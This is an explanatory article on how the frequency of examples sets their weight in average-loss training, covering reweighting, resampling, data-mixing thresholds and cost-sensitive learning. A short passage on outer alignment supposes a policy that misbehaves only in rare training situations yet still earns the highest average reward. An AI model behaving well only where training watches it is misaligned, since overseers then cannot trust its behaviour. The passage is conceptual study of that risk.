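# How the frequency of training data sets importance in average-loss machine learning

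## How does averaging the loss over examples decide what matters?

Machine learning is the practice of building a computer program, called a model, by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. In the most common version, developers collect a large set of examples, measure how wrong the model is on each one, and adjust the model to make the average of those measurements as small as they can. Developers use some form of this procedure to build spam filters, medical image classifiers and the language models behind chatbots. The average counts every example once, so a kind of case that makes up nine tenths of the examples has nine times the weight of all the others combined, even if nobody intends it. This is true for any way of grouping the cases, such as by language, dialect, disease or age group.

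### Loss, risk and the training set

The loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's output is on one example. A simple loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and its average is the error rate. Other losses are graded, and are higher for a confident mistake than for a less confident one. The training set is the set of examples that developers use to fit the model.

Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (1991) assumes that examples are drawn independently from a fixed but unknown distribution. The goal is to minimize the risk, which is the expected loss over that distribution. Because the risk can't be computed without knowing the distribution, one instead picks the model with the lowest average loss over the training set, called the empirical risk. This method is empirical risk minimization (ERM), and many older statistical methods, including least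 squares, are special cases of it.

Vapnik's own application was reading digits from the US mail. A neural network fitted by ERM to 9,709 handwritten and printed digits misread 5.1% of the 2,007 test digits, while people misread about 2.5%. The network's error rate counts every misread digit equally, so it would be the same whether the hundred or so mistakes were spread evenly across the ten digits or were concentrated on one of them.

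The theory behind the substitution is also about the average. It gives conditions under which, as examples accumulate, the risk of the selected model approaches the lowest risk among the candidate models. It does not guarantee a low loss on any particular part of the distribution.

### From the average to the groups

Suppose someone sorts the n examples of a training set into two groups, A and B, with n_A examples in one and n_B in the other. A group here is any kind of case that someone has chosen to distinguish. The total loss is the total over A plus the total over B. The total over A is n_A times the average loss within A, which is A's group risk; call it R_A. The same goes for B. Dividing everything by n gives

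average loss = (n_A / n) × R_A + (n_B / n) × R_B

The fraction n_A / n is A's share of the data, so the average loss is the sum of the group risks, each weighted by that group's share. More groups only add more terms. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) gives the same identity for a whole population, on the sole condition that the groups don't overlap and together cover everyone. Training requires no record of the groups. The weights exist for every way of dividing the data, including divisions nobody has thought of.

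Developers fit most large models by gradient descent. They compute the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would raise the average loss fastest (the gradient), take a small step the opposite way, and repeat. Because the average loss is the sum of each group's average loss multiplied by its share of the examples, each group's gradient is also multiplied by that share in every step.

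In *BRIDGE the Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) study the automated scoring of short science answers written by eighth-graders in California. Human raters had given each answer 0, 1 or 2 points. Students still learning English wrote about 14% of the answers, but their top-scoring answers made up less than 1% of the total, so ERM puts less than 1% of its weight on getting those answers right. The human scores already showed a gap between English learners and other students in how often they received top marks, and on all five test questions studied, the fitted model widened that gap by 3.4% to 9.0% of its original size.

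That result is consistent with the arithmetic of averaging but does not isolate its effect. The researchers deliberately kept the training sets small, at roughly 1,400 answers per question, so top-scoring English learners were few in number as well as small in share, and a handful of examples is hard to learn from at any weight. A group's influence on a gradient step also depends on more than its share. A group on which the model does badly can have a large gradient, and so more influence than its share suggests. This is one reason why shares alone do not determine what a model learns.

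### Two models and one average

To see how the weights affect a tradeoff between two groups, suppose group A is 95% of the data, group B is 5%, and there are two candidate models.

| | Loss on A (95%) | Loss on B (5%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.145 |
| Model 2 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.1525 |

Model 1 has the lower average loss, so ERM selects it, even though its loss on B is five times that of model 2. Moving from model 2 to model 1 lowers the loss on each A example by 0.05 and raises it on each B example by 0.80, which is 16 times as much. The average still falls because there are 19 A examples for every B example, which more than offsets the 16-fold difference.

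A small change can reverse this result. The two models tie when there are exactly 16 A examples for each B example, which makes B one seventeenth of the data, or about 5.9%. If B's share is larger, model 2 has the lower average loss. In a training set of 1,000 examples, 950 from A and 50 from B, adding ten more B examples of the same sort would be enough. Multiplying each loss on B by a number slightly above 19/16, or about 1.19, would have the same effect without changing the data. Neither change alters the models or the people or things in group B.

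The margin is narrow because of the numbers chosen for this example. If B made up 1% of the data, its losses would have to be weighted more than six times as heavily for model 2 to have the lower average loss.

Weary Travelers' October 2023 blog essay *Why do loss functions have to be additive, anyway?* argues that adding up the loss over examples makes errors interchangeable, so "one whopper of an error" can count as much as a hundred tiny ones. The essay compares this to a quiz, where a marker grades each answer separately and adds up the points, and contrasts it with the cross-examination of a witness, where a single contradiction can discredit the whole testimony. It also considers whether a small enough average must keep everything else small too. An average of zero would, but the average almost never reaches zero on fresh data, and above zero it limits everything else only loosely.

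The average loss limits a group's risk less tightly when the group's share of the examples is smaller. If losses can't be negative, a group's risk is at most the average loss divided by the group's share. With an average loss of 0.01, the risk of a group with a 5% share is therefore at most 0.20, which is somewhat reassuring. For a group with a 0.1% share, the limit is 10, which is too high to offer any reassurance.

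The same dependence appears in a definition from AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend. "Outer alignment" is the question of whether the training objective favours the intended behaviour. The forum post *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?* frames this as a question of data quality. The discussion below the post defines outer alignment for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards for its actions. It means that some aligned policy (a rule for choosing actions) earns a higher average reward on the training distribution than any unaligned policy.

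Whether an objective meets that standard can depend on how often each situation occurs in training. If a policy misbehaves only in situations that make up a thousandth of the training distribution, its average includes only a thousandth of the penalty, which a slight advantage elsewhere can offset. One commenter objected that training data never determine how a policy will behave outside them, since many policies, both good and bad, can fit the same data equally well. The reply was that the definition leaves robustness as a separate problem. That seems right, but it also means that meeting the definition would be only part of what people want.

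### Copying, sampling and weighting

The two remedies in the two-model example, adding more B examples and using a larger multiplier on B's losses, have the same effect on the objective.

Adding a second copy of an example to a training set has the same effect on which model has the lowest average loss as doubling that example's loss. Both changes add the example's loss to the total once more. In a set of n examples, adding a copy means dividing the total by n + 1 instead of n, but this difference applies equally to every model, so it can't change which one has the lowest average. Training programs usually draw examples at random, and drawing this example twice as often as any other also has the same effect, because the expected loss per draw is then exactly the average over the set with the extra copy.

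scikit-learn's *Glossary of Common Terms and API Elements*, part of the documentation for a widely used Python library, explains that giving data points whole-number weights is equivalent to duplicating each point that many times. It also warns that when fitting involves randomness, the equivalence should hold only in expectation. Some of the library's fitting procedures are sensitive to the overall scale of the weights, so dividing every weight by the same number can change the result. As of version 1.8, some procedures also do not implement the equivalence correctly.

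An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, analyse two groups whose shares in the data differ from the shares wanted in the objective. Multiplying the losses and resampling the data give the same objective and, on average, the same gradient, but the noise in the gradient differs. If a group is scarce and its losses carry a large multiplier, training uses its examples rarely and takes a very large step when it does. Sampling the group more often produces more steps of ordinary size instead. In one of their toy problems, a group that should have made up 60% of the objective was only 10% of the data. Training with multiplied losses started near the best solution and moved to a worse one after a few steps, while training with resampled data stayed near the best one.

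There are other reasons to limit the claim to the training objective. Wang and colleagues tried adding 20 duplicates of top-scoring answers by English learners to each training set. The excess gap shrank on three questions and grew on two, but no change exceeded the variation between training runs. Duplicating an answer raises its weight but adds no new wording to learn from.

### Three quantities behind one share

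When group B makes up 5% of the examples, that single number stands in for three separate quantities: how often cases like B will come up when people use the model, how many of them were collected, and how bad an error on B is compared with an error on A. The average loss does not separate these quantities.

The familiar problem is that cases can appear in the training data in different proportions from those in which they occur in use. Rolf and colleagues distinguish a group's prevalence in the population from its "allocation", its share of the dataset, and An and colleagues make the same distinction between population proportions and sampling proportions. The two can differ because some cases are easier or cheaper to record. Vapnik's setting rules this out by assuming that the training examples come from the same distribution on which the risk is defined. When that assumption fails, the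 average loss over the training set is a good estimate of the risk on the distribution that was sampled, rather than on the one where the model will be used.

There can also be good reasons to make a group's share of the training data differ from its share of the population. Rolf and colleagues model a group's risk as falling with each added example from that group, but by less each time. If the groups are otherwise equally hard to learn, the collection that minimizes the average loss over the whole population, with no special concern for the minority, contains a larger share of the minority than the population does. If the part of the risk that depends on a group's own data is inversely proportional to the number of its examples, the best collection for a population that is 95% A and 5% B would be about 19% B. But unless someone corrected for it, plain ERM on that collection would give B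 nearly four times the weight that its frequency in use implies.

How often a case occurs and how often someone recorded it are matters of fact, at least once the model's intended uses are settled. Deciding how much worse it is to fail on one kind of case than another requires a value judgement, though facts about consequences bear on it. Plain ERM treats a unit of loss as equally bad on every example, and people disagree about whether keeping that default is itself a value judgement.

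You can't tell from a group's weight in the objective which combination of frequency and error severity is behind it. A ratio of 1 to 19 between B and A is right if B is one case in twenty and errors on the two groups are equally serious. It is also right if B is one case in a hundred and an error there is about five times as bad, or if B is one case in five and an error there is about a fifth as bad.

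Maloof (2003), in *Learning When Data Sets are Imbalanced and When Costs are Unequal*, credits Breiman and colleagues (1984) with observing that a class with fewer training examples gets a lower implied cost of error, which is a problem when the real cost is higher. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* proves a rule for changing the proportion of one class in a two-class problem so that an ordinary learning method makes the right decisions for given costs. But it also argues that the change has little effect with some standard methods.

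Maloof's own data come close to the 95-to-5 split of the invented example. Software had marked 17,829 shapes in aerial images as possible rooftops, and an expert labelled 781 of them, or 4.4%, as actual rooftops. One learning method reached 95.7% accuracy but found only 2% of the rooftops, because it had learned to answer "not a rooftop" nearly every time. Another reached only 90.8% accuracy but found 56% of the rooftops, while wrongly flagging 7.6% of the other shapes. Accuracy is an average that counts every mistake equally, so the first method scores higher even though it misses almost every rooftop. Maloof's figures imply that the second method is better once a missed rooftop is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. Maloof and his colleagues knew that missing a rooftop was much the worse mistake, but they had no way to determine how much worse.

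## When does a group's share of the data change what a model learns?

A group's share sets its weight in the average loss, but changing the weight does not always change the model. In the two-model example, a small increase in B's share reversed the result because model 1 was better on A and model 2 was better on B. If a third candidate had a loss of 0.10 on A and 0.20 on B, it would have the lowest average loss at every share. Weights affect what a model learns only when it cannot do as well as possible on every group at once, which depends on its capacity, the amount of data, and whether the input shows which group a case belongs to.

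### A learner with no limits

A hypothetical learner that can represent any rule and trains on unlimited data can minimize the expected loss at each input separately, because its prediction for one input doesn't constrain its prediction for another. Making an input ten times as common multiplies its part of the average loss by ten, but the same prediction still minimizes it. The same is true for any nonzero weights that depend only on the input. This learner would translate Icelandic equally well whether Icelandic made up 0.1% or 50% of its data, because the text itself shows which language it is in.

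Weights that depend on the label, which is the right answer attached to an example, do change the best prediction. Suppose that 20% of patients with a certain scan have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 4. The usual loss for a model that outputs probabilities is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. Without weights, its average is lowest when the model predicts 20%. If developers multiply the loss on every patient with the disease by 4, the best prediction becomes

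(4 × 0.2) / (4 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8) = 0.5

The weights multiply the predicted odds by 4, from 1:4 to 1:1. Collecting four times as many patients with the disease has the same effect. If a hospital trains a model on such data without correcting for it, the model will overstate the risk, however large it is.

A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far, and the label is the token that came next. The frequency of each continuation after a passage therefore determines the answer, while the frequency of the passage itself only sets the weight on that input. If 70% of texts with a given beginning continue with the claim X, the log loss is lowest when the model gives X a probability of 70%. A model that draws its output from those probabilities will output X 70% of the time, whether or not X is true. Copying every text on the subject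 ten times would change nothing for the ideal learner, but adding one more copy of only the texts that continue with X would raise the odds of X from 7:3 to 14:3, a probability of about 82%.

The 70% can also depend on the shares of groups that the input does not reveal. Suppose two thirds of these texts are news articles, 95% of which say X, and one third are forum posts, 20% of which say X. If the opening words show which kind of text it is, the ideal model predicts 95% for articles and 20% for posts, regardless of the mix. If they don't, it predicts 70%, and changing the mix changes that number. A short question typed into a chatbot may give few such clues, so the shares of different sources could matter there even for a very capable model.

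### A model that fits every training example

Real training sets are finite, and large neural networks can often fit every example in them. When the loss on every example is close to zero, so is any weighted average of those losses. The many models that fit the training data perfectly then have the same objective value, although they may differ on new data. The training procedure determines which of these models results.

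Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small photographs, half of each, with weights on the two classes ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. The effect faded with further epochs (passes through the training data), and after 1,000 epochs the weights had no clear relation to the number of images classified as dogs.

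The differently weighted networks also tended to give individual test images the same label. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings agreed on an image's label, compared with 78% of networks that had the same weighting but different random starting points. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because each weighting's label was the majority vote of nine networks, which removes some of the randomness. But they suggest that a 256-fold weight made no more difference in the end than the random start did.

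A photograph of a cat is always labeled "cat", so even an ideal learner with unlimited data would give the same answers at any weighting. Byrd and Lipton therefore repeated the test after flipping 5% of the labels in each class. This made the odds that a cat picture is labeled "cat" 19 to 1, so an ideal learner with a weight of more than 19 on dogs would call every picture a dog. Weighting still had no meaningful effect on the real network, because it had fitted the flipped labels along with the rest.

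Two common techniques restored part of the effect. L2 regularization adds a penalty for large parameters to the loss, and batch normalization rescales the values passing between the layers of a network. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not restore it. With L2 regularization, however, the influence of a weight of 10 depends on the strength of the penalty, which developers usually set for other reasons.

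### Why the weights fade

A classifier's score for a training example is positive if its answer is right and grows with the example's distance from the boundary between the classes. Once the classifier gets every training example right, scaling up all its parameters by the same factor lowers the loss further, so gradient descent keeps enlarging them. The log loss falls roughly exponentially with the score, so the examples nearest the boundary come to account for almost all of the remaining loss.

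Suppose one example has weight 256 and a score of 2, another has weight 1 and a score of 1, and the loss is *e* to the power of minus the score. The first example then contributes about 94 times as much loss as the second. If the parameters grow until the scores are 20 and 10, the second contributes 86 times as much as the first, because the weights stay fixed while the effect of the gap between the scores grows exponentially.

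As a result, the boundary moves towards the one with the widest gap to the nearest examples, known as the maximum-margin boundary. Its position depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove this for linear classifiers on data that a straight boundary can separate. The weights affect only the speed of training, which is faster if the examples near the boundary have larger weights. Their bound on the distance from the final boundary shrinks in proportion to 1/log *t* after *t* steps. Halving it therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million, which fits the slow fading in the experiments.

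Xu and colleagues show that importance weights do have a lasting effect on the solution when no straight boundary separates the data and some errors are therefore unavoidable. For nonlinear networks that separate the data, they prove only that, with an L2-type penalty that shrinks towards zero, the best solution reaches the same margin whatever the weights.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument to weights that change during training, including those in group DRO without regularization. The argument is simplest for a linear model with more parameters than examples, trained on squared error. Every gradient step adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters, and the weights only affect which combination is added. If no training input is a combination of the others, exactly one set of parameters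 reachable in this way fits all the examples, so every weighting that reaches a perfect fit ends at the same point. Zhai and colleagues checked this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same values for the model's 784 parameters.

They prove a similar result for extremely wide neural networks, and show that L2 regularization makes a real difference only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. They also point to losses that fall more slowly than an exponential. If the loss is one over a power of the score, multiplying all the scores by the same number shrinks every example's loss by the same factor, so a weight of 256 keeps its relative effect.

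These theorems describe where training ends if it goes on long enough, and Zhai and colleagues say a main limitation is that they don't consider early stopping. When Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to recognize paraphrases, the effect of the most extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle, while developers usually train BERT on such a task for three or four.

### A model without room for everything

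When a model can't fit all of its data, each group's share of the data influences where the model makes errors. Suppose a model can output only one number for everybody, the right number is 10 for group A and 20 for group B, and the loss is the squared error. The output that minimizes the average loss is the average of 10 and 20 weighted by the groups' shares, which is 10.5 if B makes up 5% of the data and 15 if B makes up half.

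Laws can impose a similar limit. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) gives the example of the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which people commonly read as forbidding lenders to use different models for different groups. If income predicts default differently in two groups, a single linear model must compromise between them, and each group's weight in the average loss determines how closely the model fits it.

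In these examples a slightly larger share changes the model slightly, but language models can respond much more abruptly. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) invented biographies of 320,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They wrote the facts in varied sentences, mixed them into a large collection of educational web pages, and trained language models from scratch on the mixture. To test a model, they gave it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether it completed the fact exactly. Guessing would succeed 0.44% of the time.

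Models with 70 million parameters, each trained on 32 billion tokens, gave these results, averaged over three runs:

| Biographies' share of the mixture | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.30 | 7.3% |
| 0.35 | 27.5% |
| 0.40 | 40.4% |
| 0.45 | 58.1% |

The models learned almost nothing at shares up to 0.25. Models with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, stayed near zero up to a share of 0.3 and reached about 80% at 0.4. The loss showed the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't come from marking each answer as only right or wrong.

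To test whether the models with low shares had not seen each biography often enough, Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model sixteen times as long at a share of 0.2. It still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. At a share of 0.45 in the ordinary run, it recalled 58% of the facts after seeing each biography only about 450 times. The 410-million-parameter model also stayed near zero at a share of 0.2 after about 200 exposures, twice as many as it had needed at 0.4.

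At shares above 0.4, the training needed to reach a given accuracy was roughly inversely proportional to the group's share, as it would be if only the number of exposures mattered. Below 0.4, the required training grew much faster as the share fell. At 0.25, it was more than twice what even an exponential curve fitted to the higher shares predicted.

### The knapsack argument

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by comparing training to packing a knapsack. A model can store a limited amount of information, *M*. If it spends *m* of that on biographies and the rest on web text, and *r* is the biographies' share of the mixture, its average loss is

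*r* × (loss on biographies with capacity *m*) + (1 − *r*) × (loss on web text with capacity *M* − *m*)

Every invented fact is equally common, and knowing one is no help with another. Each unit of capacity spent on biographies therefore lowers the biography loss by the same amount, *p*, until the model has stored them all. Here *p* is how often a given fact comes up within the biographies. Web text gives diminishing returns, because the first units of capacity go to patterns that appear everywhere and later ones to rarer patterns. Let *v* be the amount by which the last unit lowers the web loss when the whole capacity goes to web text. Moving a first unit to biographies lowers the average loss only if

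*r* × *p* > (1 − *r*) × *v*

In an invented example, *p* = 0.006 and *v* = 0.002. When biographies have a share of 0.2, moving the unit of capacity from web text to biographies lowers the average loss by 0.0012 on biographies but raises it by 0.0016 on web text, so the best use of capacity is to store no biographies. At a share of 0.3, the reduction is 0.0018 and the increase is 0.0014, so storing biographies lowers the average loss overall. The two effects are equal at a share of 0.25. Below that share, longer training does not help, because a model that stores no biographies already has the lowest average loss.

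Above the threshold, training shifts capacity from web text to the biographies until shifting more would raise the average loss. A model can therefore store only some of the biographies, which is consistent with the steep climb in the table rather than a single jump. The 70-million-parameter model recalled 87% of the facts at a share of 0.8, so it had enough capacity for most of them. At lower shares, using that capacity for web text reduced the average loss more.

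The argument also predicts that the threshold falls as models get larger. A larger model has already learned the more valuable patterns in web text, so *v* is smaller and rarer facts become worth storing. Gu and colleagues predicted from the web loss that doubling a model's size would lower the minimum frequency at which it learns a fact by a factor of about 2.4. In a separate experiment with biographies that appeared at widely differing frequencies, the factor was about 2.2. They also tested three families of publicly released models, using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how common a real fact is, and found that larger models generally knew facts that were less popular. A small model's failure to learn from a source is therefore weak evidence that a larger one would fail too, which is a problem for developers who choose mixtures by running small trial models.

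Gu and colleagues raised a model's recall of biographical facts by removing some of the biographies from its training data. When all 1.28 million biographies made up 20% of the training data, the 410-million-parameter model recalled 0.4% of the facts. Recall rose to 37% when they kept a random half of the biographies and held the share at 20%. It was 40% when they kept 56% of the biographies, but only about 1% when they kept 62.5%. The biographies' total share stayed the same throughout, but each remaining fact appeared more often when there were fewer biographies, so in this case recall depended on the share of each fact rather than the share of the whole dataset.

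The evidence for the knapsack account is good but indirect. Its prediction about model size was close to the experimental result, and calculating the slope of a line showed the same kind of threshold. But the account assumes that training finds the best use of capacity and that biographies and web text have nothing in common. Most of the experiments were also run only once because of the cost. Gu and colleagues note that a source like Wikipedia contains many kinds of knowledge with different thresholds, so its overall curve may be smoother even if single facts still have sharp ones.

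### Weight and sample size

Collecting more examples of a group raises its weight in the average loss and gives the model more information about the group, while scaling up the loss on existing examples only raises the weight.

Rolf and colleagues describe the effect of the additional information with a formula. If a training set has *n* examples, of which *n_g* belong to group *g*, then the group's risk is approximately

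R_g ≈ σ_g² / *n_g*^*p* + τ_g² / *n*^*q* + δ_g

The first term is error that only examples from the group can reduce. The second is error that examples from any group can reduce, and the third is error that remains however much data there is. The exponents *p* and *q* set how quickly the returns from more data diminish. This *p* is unrelated to the *p* in the knapsack argument.

In a linear model where two groups, A and B, have the same slopes but different baselines, examples from both groups help to estimate the slopes, but only examples from B help to estimate B's baseline. With 50 examples from B, the error in that baseline adds 1/50, or 2%, to the unavoidable error on the group. With 5,000, it adds 0.02%. Giving each of the 50 examples a weight of 19 would not change the 2%, because there would still be only 50 examples.

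When Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to real data, the balance between the first two terms varied widely from task to task. In a task with photographs of animals and vehicles, nearly all of the reducible error depended on examples from the group itself, and halving it took roughly four times as many of them. In predicting book review ratings, the total number of examples also mattered. Very different parameter values could fit the same data, so the formula is more useful for describing the shape of the curve than for forecasting. Reweighting and group DRO helped most when a group had a very small share of the training set, and helped less once the data contained a good mix of groups.

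In Byrd and Lipton's cat and dog experiments, removing examples from one class made the networks predict the other class more often, but lowering that class's weight had no lasting effect. Increasing the weight of the scarcer class after the removal did not reverse this shift.

Fallah and colleagues conclude that someone can oversample a group without deciding that it counts for more. In their model, a planner decides how much each group's errors matter, then separately decides how many examples to collect from each. If the planner knows how the groups' characteristics are distributed, the planner should collect more from groups that matter more and from groups with noisier outcomes. If the planner must also estimate those distributions and the groups are very different, the best plan moves towards equal numbers, even when the planner cares more about one group. Limited data can raise one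 group's error while lowering the other's, so the finished model may favour a group more than the planner intended.

At a fixed share, more examples do not always help, as the discarded biographies showed. In the setting Rolf and colleagues study, an additional example helps the model predict other members of the group. But an additional invented biography does not help the model with any other person, and at a fixed share it makes every other biography appear less often.

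### Which case applies to current training

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, is mostly a case of limited capacity. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, as in typical practice, the model saw most of the web text at most once, so it could not fit each page by repetition. Shares therefore matter, but a larger share adds little for a fact already far above the threshold for a given model, whereas a modest increase can determine whether the model learns a fact near the threshold at all.

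Some valued sources make up a very small share of the training data. Gu and colleagues report that in the pretraining data of OLMo 2, an openly documented family of models, over 95% of the tokens came from the web and less than 0.1% from Wikipedia. Their threshold of about 0.25 does not apply to these figures because it is specific to a particular set of biographies and a very small model. Popular facts from Wikipedia also appear on many other pages.

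Fine-tuning, further training of a pretrained model on a smaller and more specific dataset, can fall into either case. After a few epochs, weighting usually still has some effect, as it did with BERT. The effect fades as many epochs on a small dataset bring the model closer to a perfect fit. Continued training on a broad mixture still involves a tradeoff. When Gu and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter pretrained model further on real Wikipedia biographies at a share of 0.2, its loss on general text rose so much that they stopped before it had learned many of the biographies.

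None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, so we have to infer how shares affect it from its objective, which is the average reward over a set of tasks. If one model could earn the highest reward on every task, the tasks' shares would not affect which model is best, but they could still affect training before it reaches that model. Standard methods make rewarded attempts more likely. When all of a model's attempts at a task earn the same reward, that task does not, on average, push the model in any direction. A larger share therefore does nothing for a task the model always or never solves, and shares should matter most for tasks it sometimes solves.

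## Can importance be set by multiplying losses by chosen weights?

A group's share of the training data can differ from how often its cases come up in use, and it takes no account of how bad an error on them is. Developers can correct both faults by multiplying each example's loss by

weight = (frequency in use ÷ frequency in training) × cost of an error

Suppose group B makes up 5% of the training examples but 10% of the cases in deployment, and an error on B is four times as bad as an error on A. Each B example gets a weight of (0.10 ÷ 0.05) × 4 = 8, and each A example gets (0.90 ÷ 0.95) × 1, or about 0.95. B's share of the total weight is about 31%, compared with 5% under plain ERM.

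Developers can estimate the first factor from data, at least when they know where people will use the model, but someone has to choose the second.

### Correcting the frequencies

Survey statisticians have long given more weight to answers from people who are underrepresented in their samples. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) shows when the same correction is best for fitting a predictive model. The correction multiplies the loss on each input by the input's frequency in use divided by its frequency in training. An input that makes up 1% of the training data and 3% of the cases in use gets a weight of 3, so it counts for 3% of the average.

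This makes the weighted training loss an unbiased estimate of the risk in use if two conditions hold. The first is covariate shift, which means that the frequency of inputs may differ between training and use, but the probability of each answer given an input stays the same. The second is that every kind of input that occurs in use can also occur in training, because an input that never appears in training has no loss to weight.

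Shimodaira showed that with very large samples, this ratio is the best weight if the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the true relationship. If some setting does match it, equal weights are best, because weighting the inputs mostly adds noise. With moderate samples, the best weights lie between equal weights and this ratio.

The ratio is easiest to estimate when the training data include each example's group. In *Weighted Empirical Risk Minimization*, Vogel, Achab and colleagues (2020) divide each group's known share of the population, which might come from a census, by its share of the training set. They assume that each group has the same mix of cases in the training set as in the population. If a hospital's records of a disease include only severe cases, weighting those records more heavily still leaves the model with no mild cases to learn from.

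Sometimes developers don't know how common a class will be where a classifier is used, but they do have unlabeled data from that setting. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, describe a method that estimates how common the class is from the classifier's known error rates and its predictions on the unlabeled data. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it, and it flags 24% of all patients at a new hospital. The method estimates that 20% of those patients have the disease, because 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%. This works only if the classifier still flags 80% of patients with the disease and 10% of patients without it at the new hospital.

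When groups or classes aren't recorded, developers have to estimate the ratio for each input, such as a photograph. Kimura and Hino report that these estimates become much less accurate when the two distributions are far apart, which is when the correction matters most.

### The price in effective sample size

Unequal weights make the average loss noisier, because a few examples account for more of it. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size:

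effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

It is the number of equally weighted examples whose average would be as noisy as the weighted one, if losses vary by the same amount in every group. For 1,000 examples, 50 from B and 950 from A, it falls as B's share of the objective rises:

| B's share of the objective | Weight on each B example | Weight on each A example | Effective sample size |
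|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 2 | 0.95 | 950 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.84 | 679 |
| 50% | 10 | 0.53 | 190 |

Doubling B's share of the average adds very little noise. Raising it to half makes the weighted average of 1,000 examples about as noisy as an equally weighted average of 190, because half of it then depends on 50 examples. For a group that starts at 1%, raising its share to half would reduce the equivalent number to about 40. The formula measures noise in the objective, so it doesn't directly predict the trained model's accuracy.

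Theoretical guarantees also weaken as a group's share of the training data shrinks. Vogel and colleagues prove an upper limit on the model's extra error. One term in that limit grows with the inverse square of the smallest group's training share, so the term is 100 times as large when the share is a tenth as large. They say their method is not meant for problems where almost no examples of a class are available.

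One way to reduce the noise, while accepting some bias, is to flatten the weights by raising each ratio to a power between 0 and 1. Kimura and Hino attribute this idea to Shimodaira. In the example above, taking the square root of the weights that give B half of the objective changes them to about 3.2 and 0.73. B's share of the objective is then about 19%, and the effective sample size is about 718. Another method caps the weights by dividing the frequency in use by a mixture of the two frequencies. With an equal mixture, no weight can exceed 2.

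### Choosing the costs

Research on cost-sensitive learning deals with the second factor. In *When Does Imbalanced Data Require Cost-Sensitive Learning?*, Margineantu says that when an application has rare classes, the main problem is usually that errors on them have a different cost, rather than the rarity itself.

Costs matter most directly when someone turns a probability into a decision. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* sets out the costs in a table, with one entry for each combination of a prediction and a true class, and chooses the prediction with the lowest expected cost. If correct predictions cost nothing, the best policy is to predict that a patient has a disease whenever its probability is above

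cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

If a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, the cutoff is a 50% chance of disease. If a missed case is 99 times as bad, the cutoff is 1%, so the right decision for a patient with a 2% chance of disease is to act as if the disease were present.

Costs can also differ between examples of the same class. In the paper's credit card example, approving a fraudulent purchase loses its full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Refusing a fraudulent purchase gains the equivalent of $20, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one loses $20, because it annoys the customer. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 purchase if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 purchase if it is above about 4%.

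The amount of a purchase is recorded, but valuing a customer's annoyance at $20 is a judgement, and deciding how much errors matter in medicine requires much harder judgements. Fixed weights require someone to make these judgements in advance. Group DRO does not, because it raises the weight of whichever group currently has the highest loss.

### Weighting during training or afterwards

Developers who have chosen error costs can multiply the losses by them during training, or train without weights and apply the costs to the finished model's probabilities. The first option seems natural when the evaluation also weights errors by cost, because training with the same weights should improve the result. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) gives this reason for weighting each example's loss by its own cost.

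In *Misaligned by Design*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in two applications. In the first, they trained neural networks on 91,324 chest X-rays, each labeled with one disease or "no finding". They trained five networks with pneumonia weighted 99 to 1 against every other class, as if missing it were 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and five without class weights. They then took the unweighted networks' predictions, multiplied each class's probability by its weight, and rescaled the results to add up to 100%. Weighting changes an ideal learner's best prediction in the same way. A predicted 1% chance of pneumonia becomes 50%, and 2% becomes about 67%, so the 1% cutoff implied by the 99-to-1 weighting becomes a 50% cutoff.

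They scored both methods on X-rays held back from training, using the weighted loss that only the first method had been trained to minimize. For pneumonia, the adjusted predictions had the lower weighted loss after every epoch and in every run. The researchers repeated the comparison with other diseases, with weights that made all the X-ray classes count equally, and with two standard collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These are the averages over five runs, taking each run at its best point:

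| Class given 99 times the weight | Weighted loss, weighted training | Weighted loss, adjusted afterwards | Utility, weighted training | Utility, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
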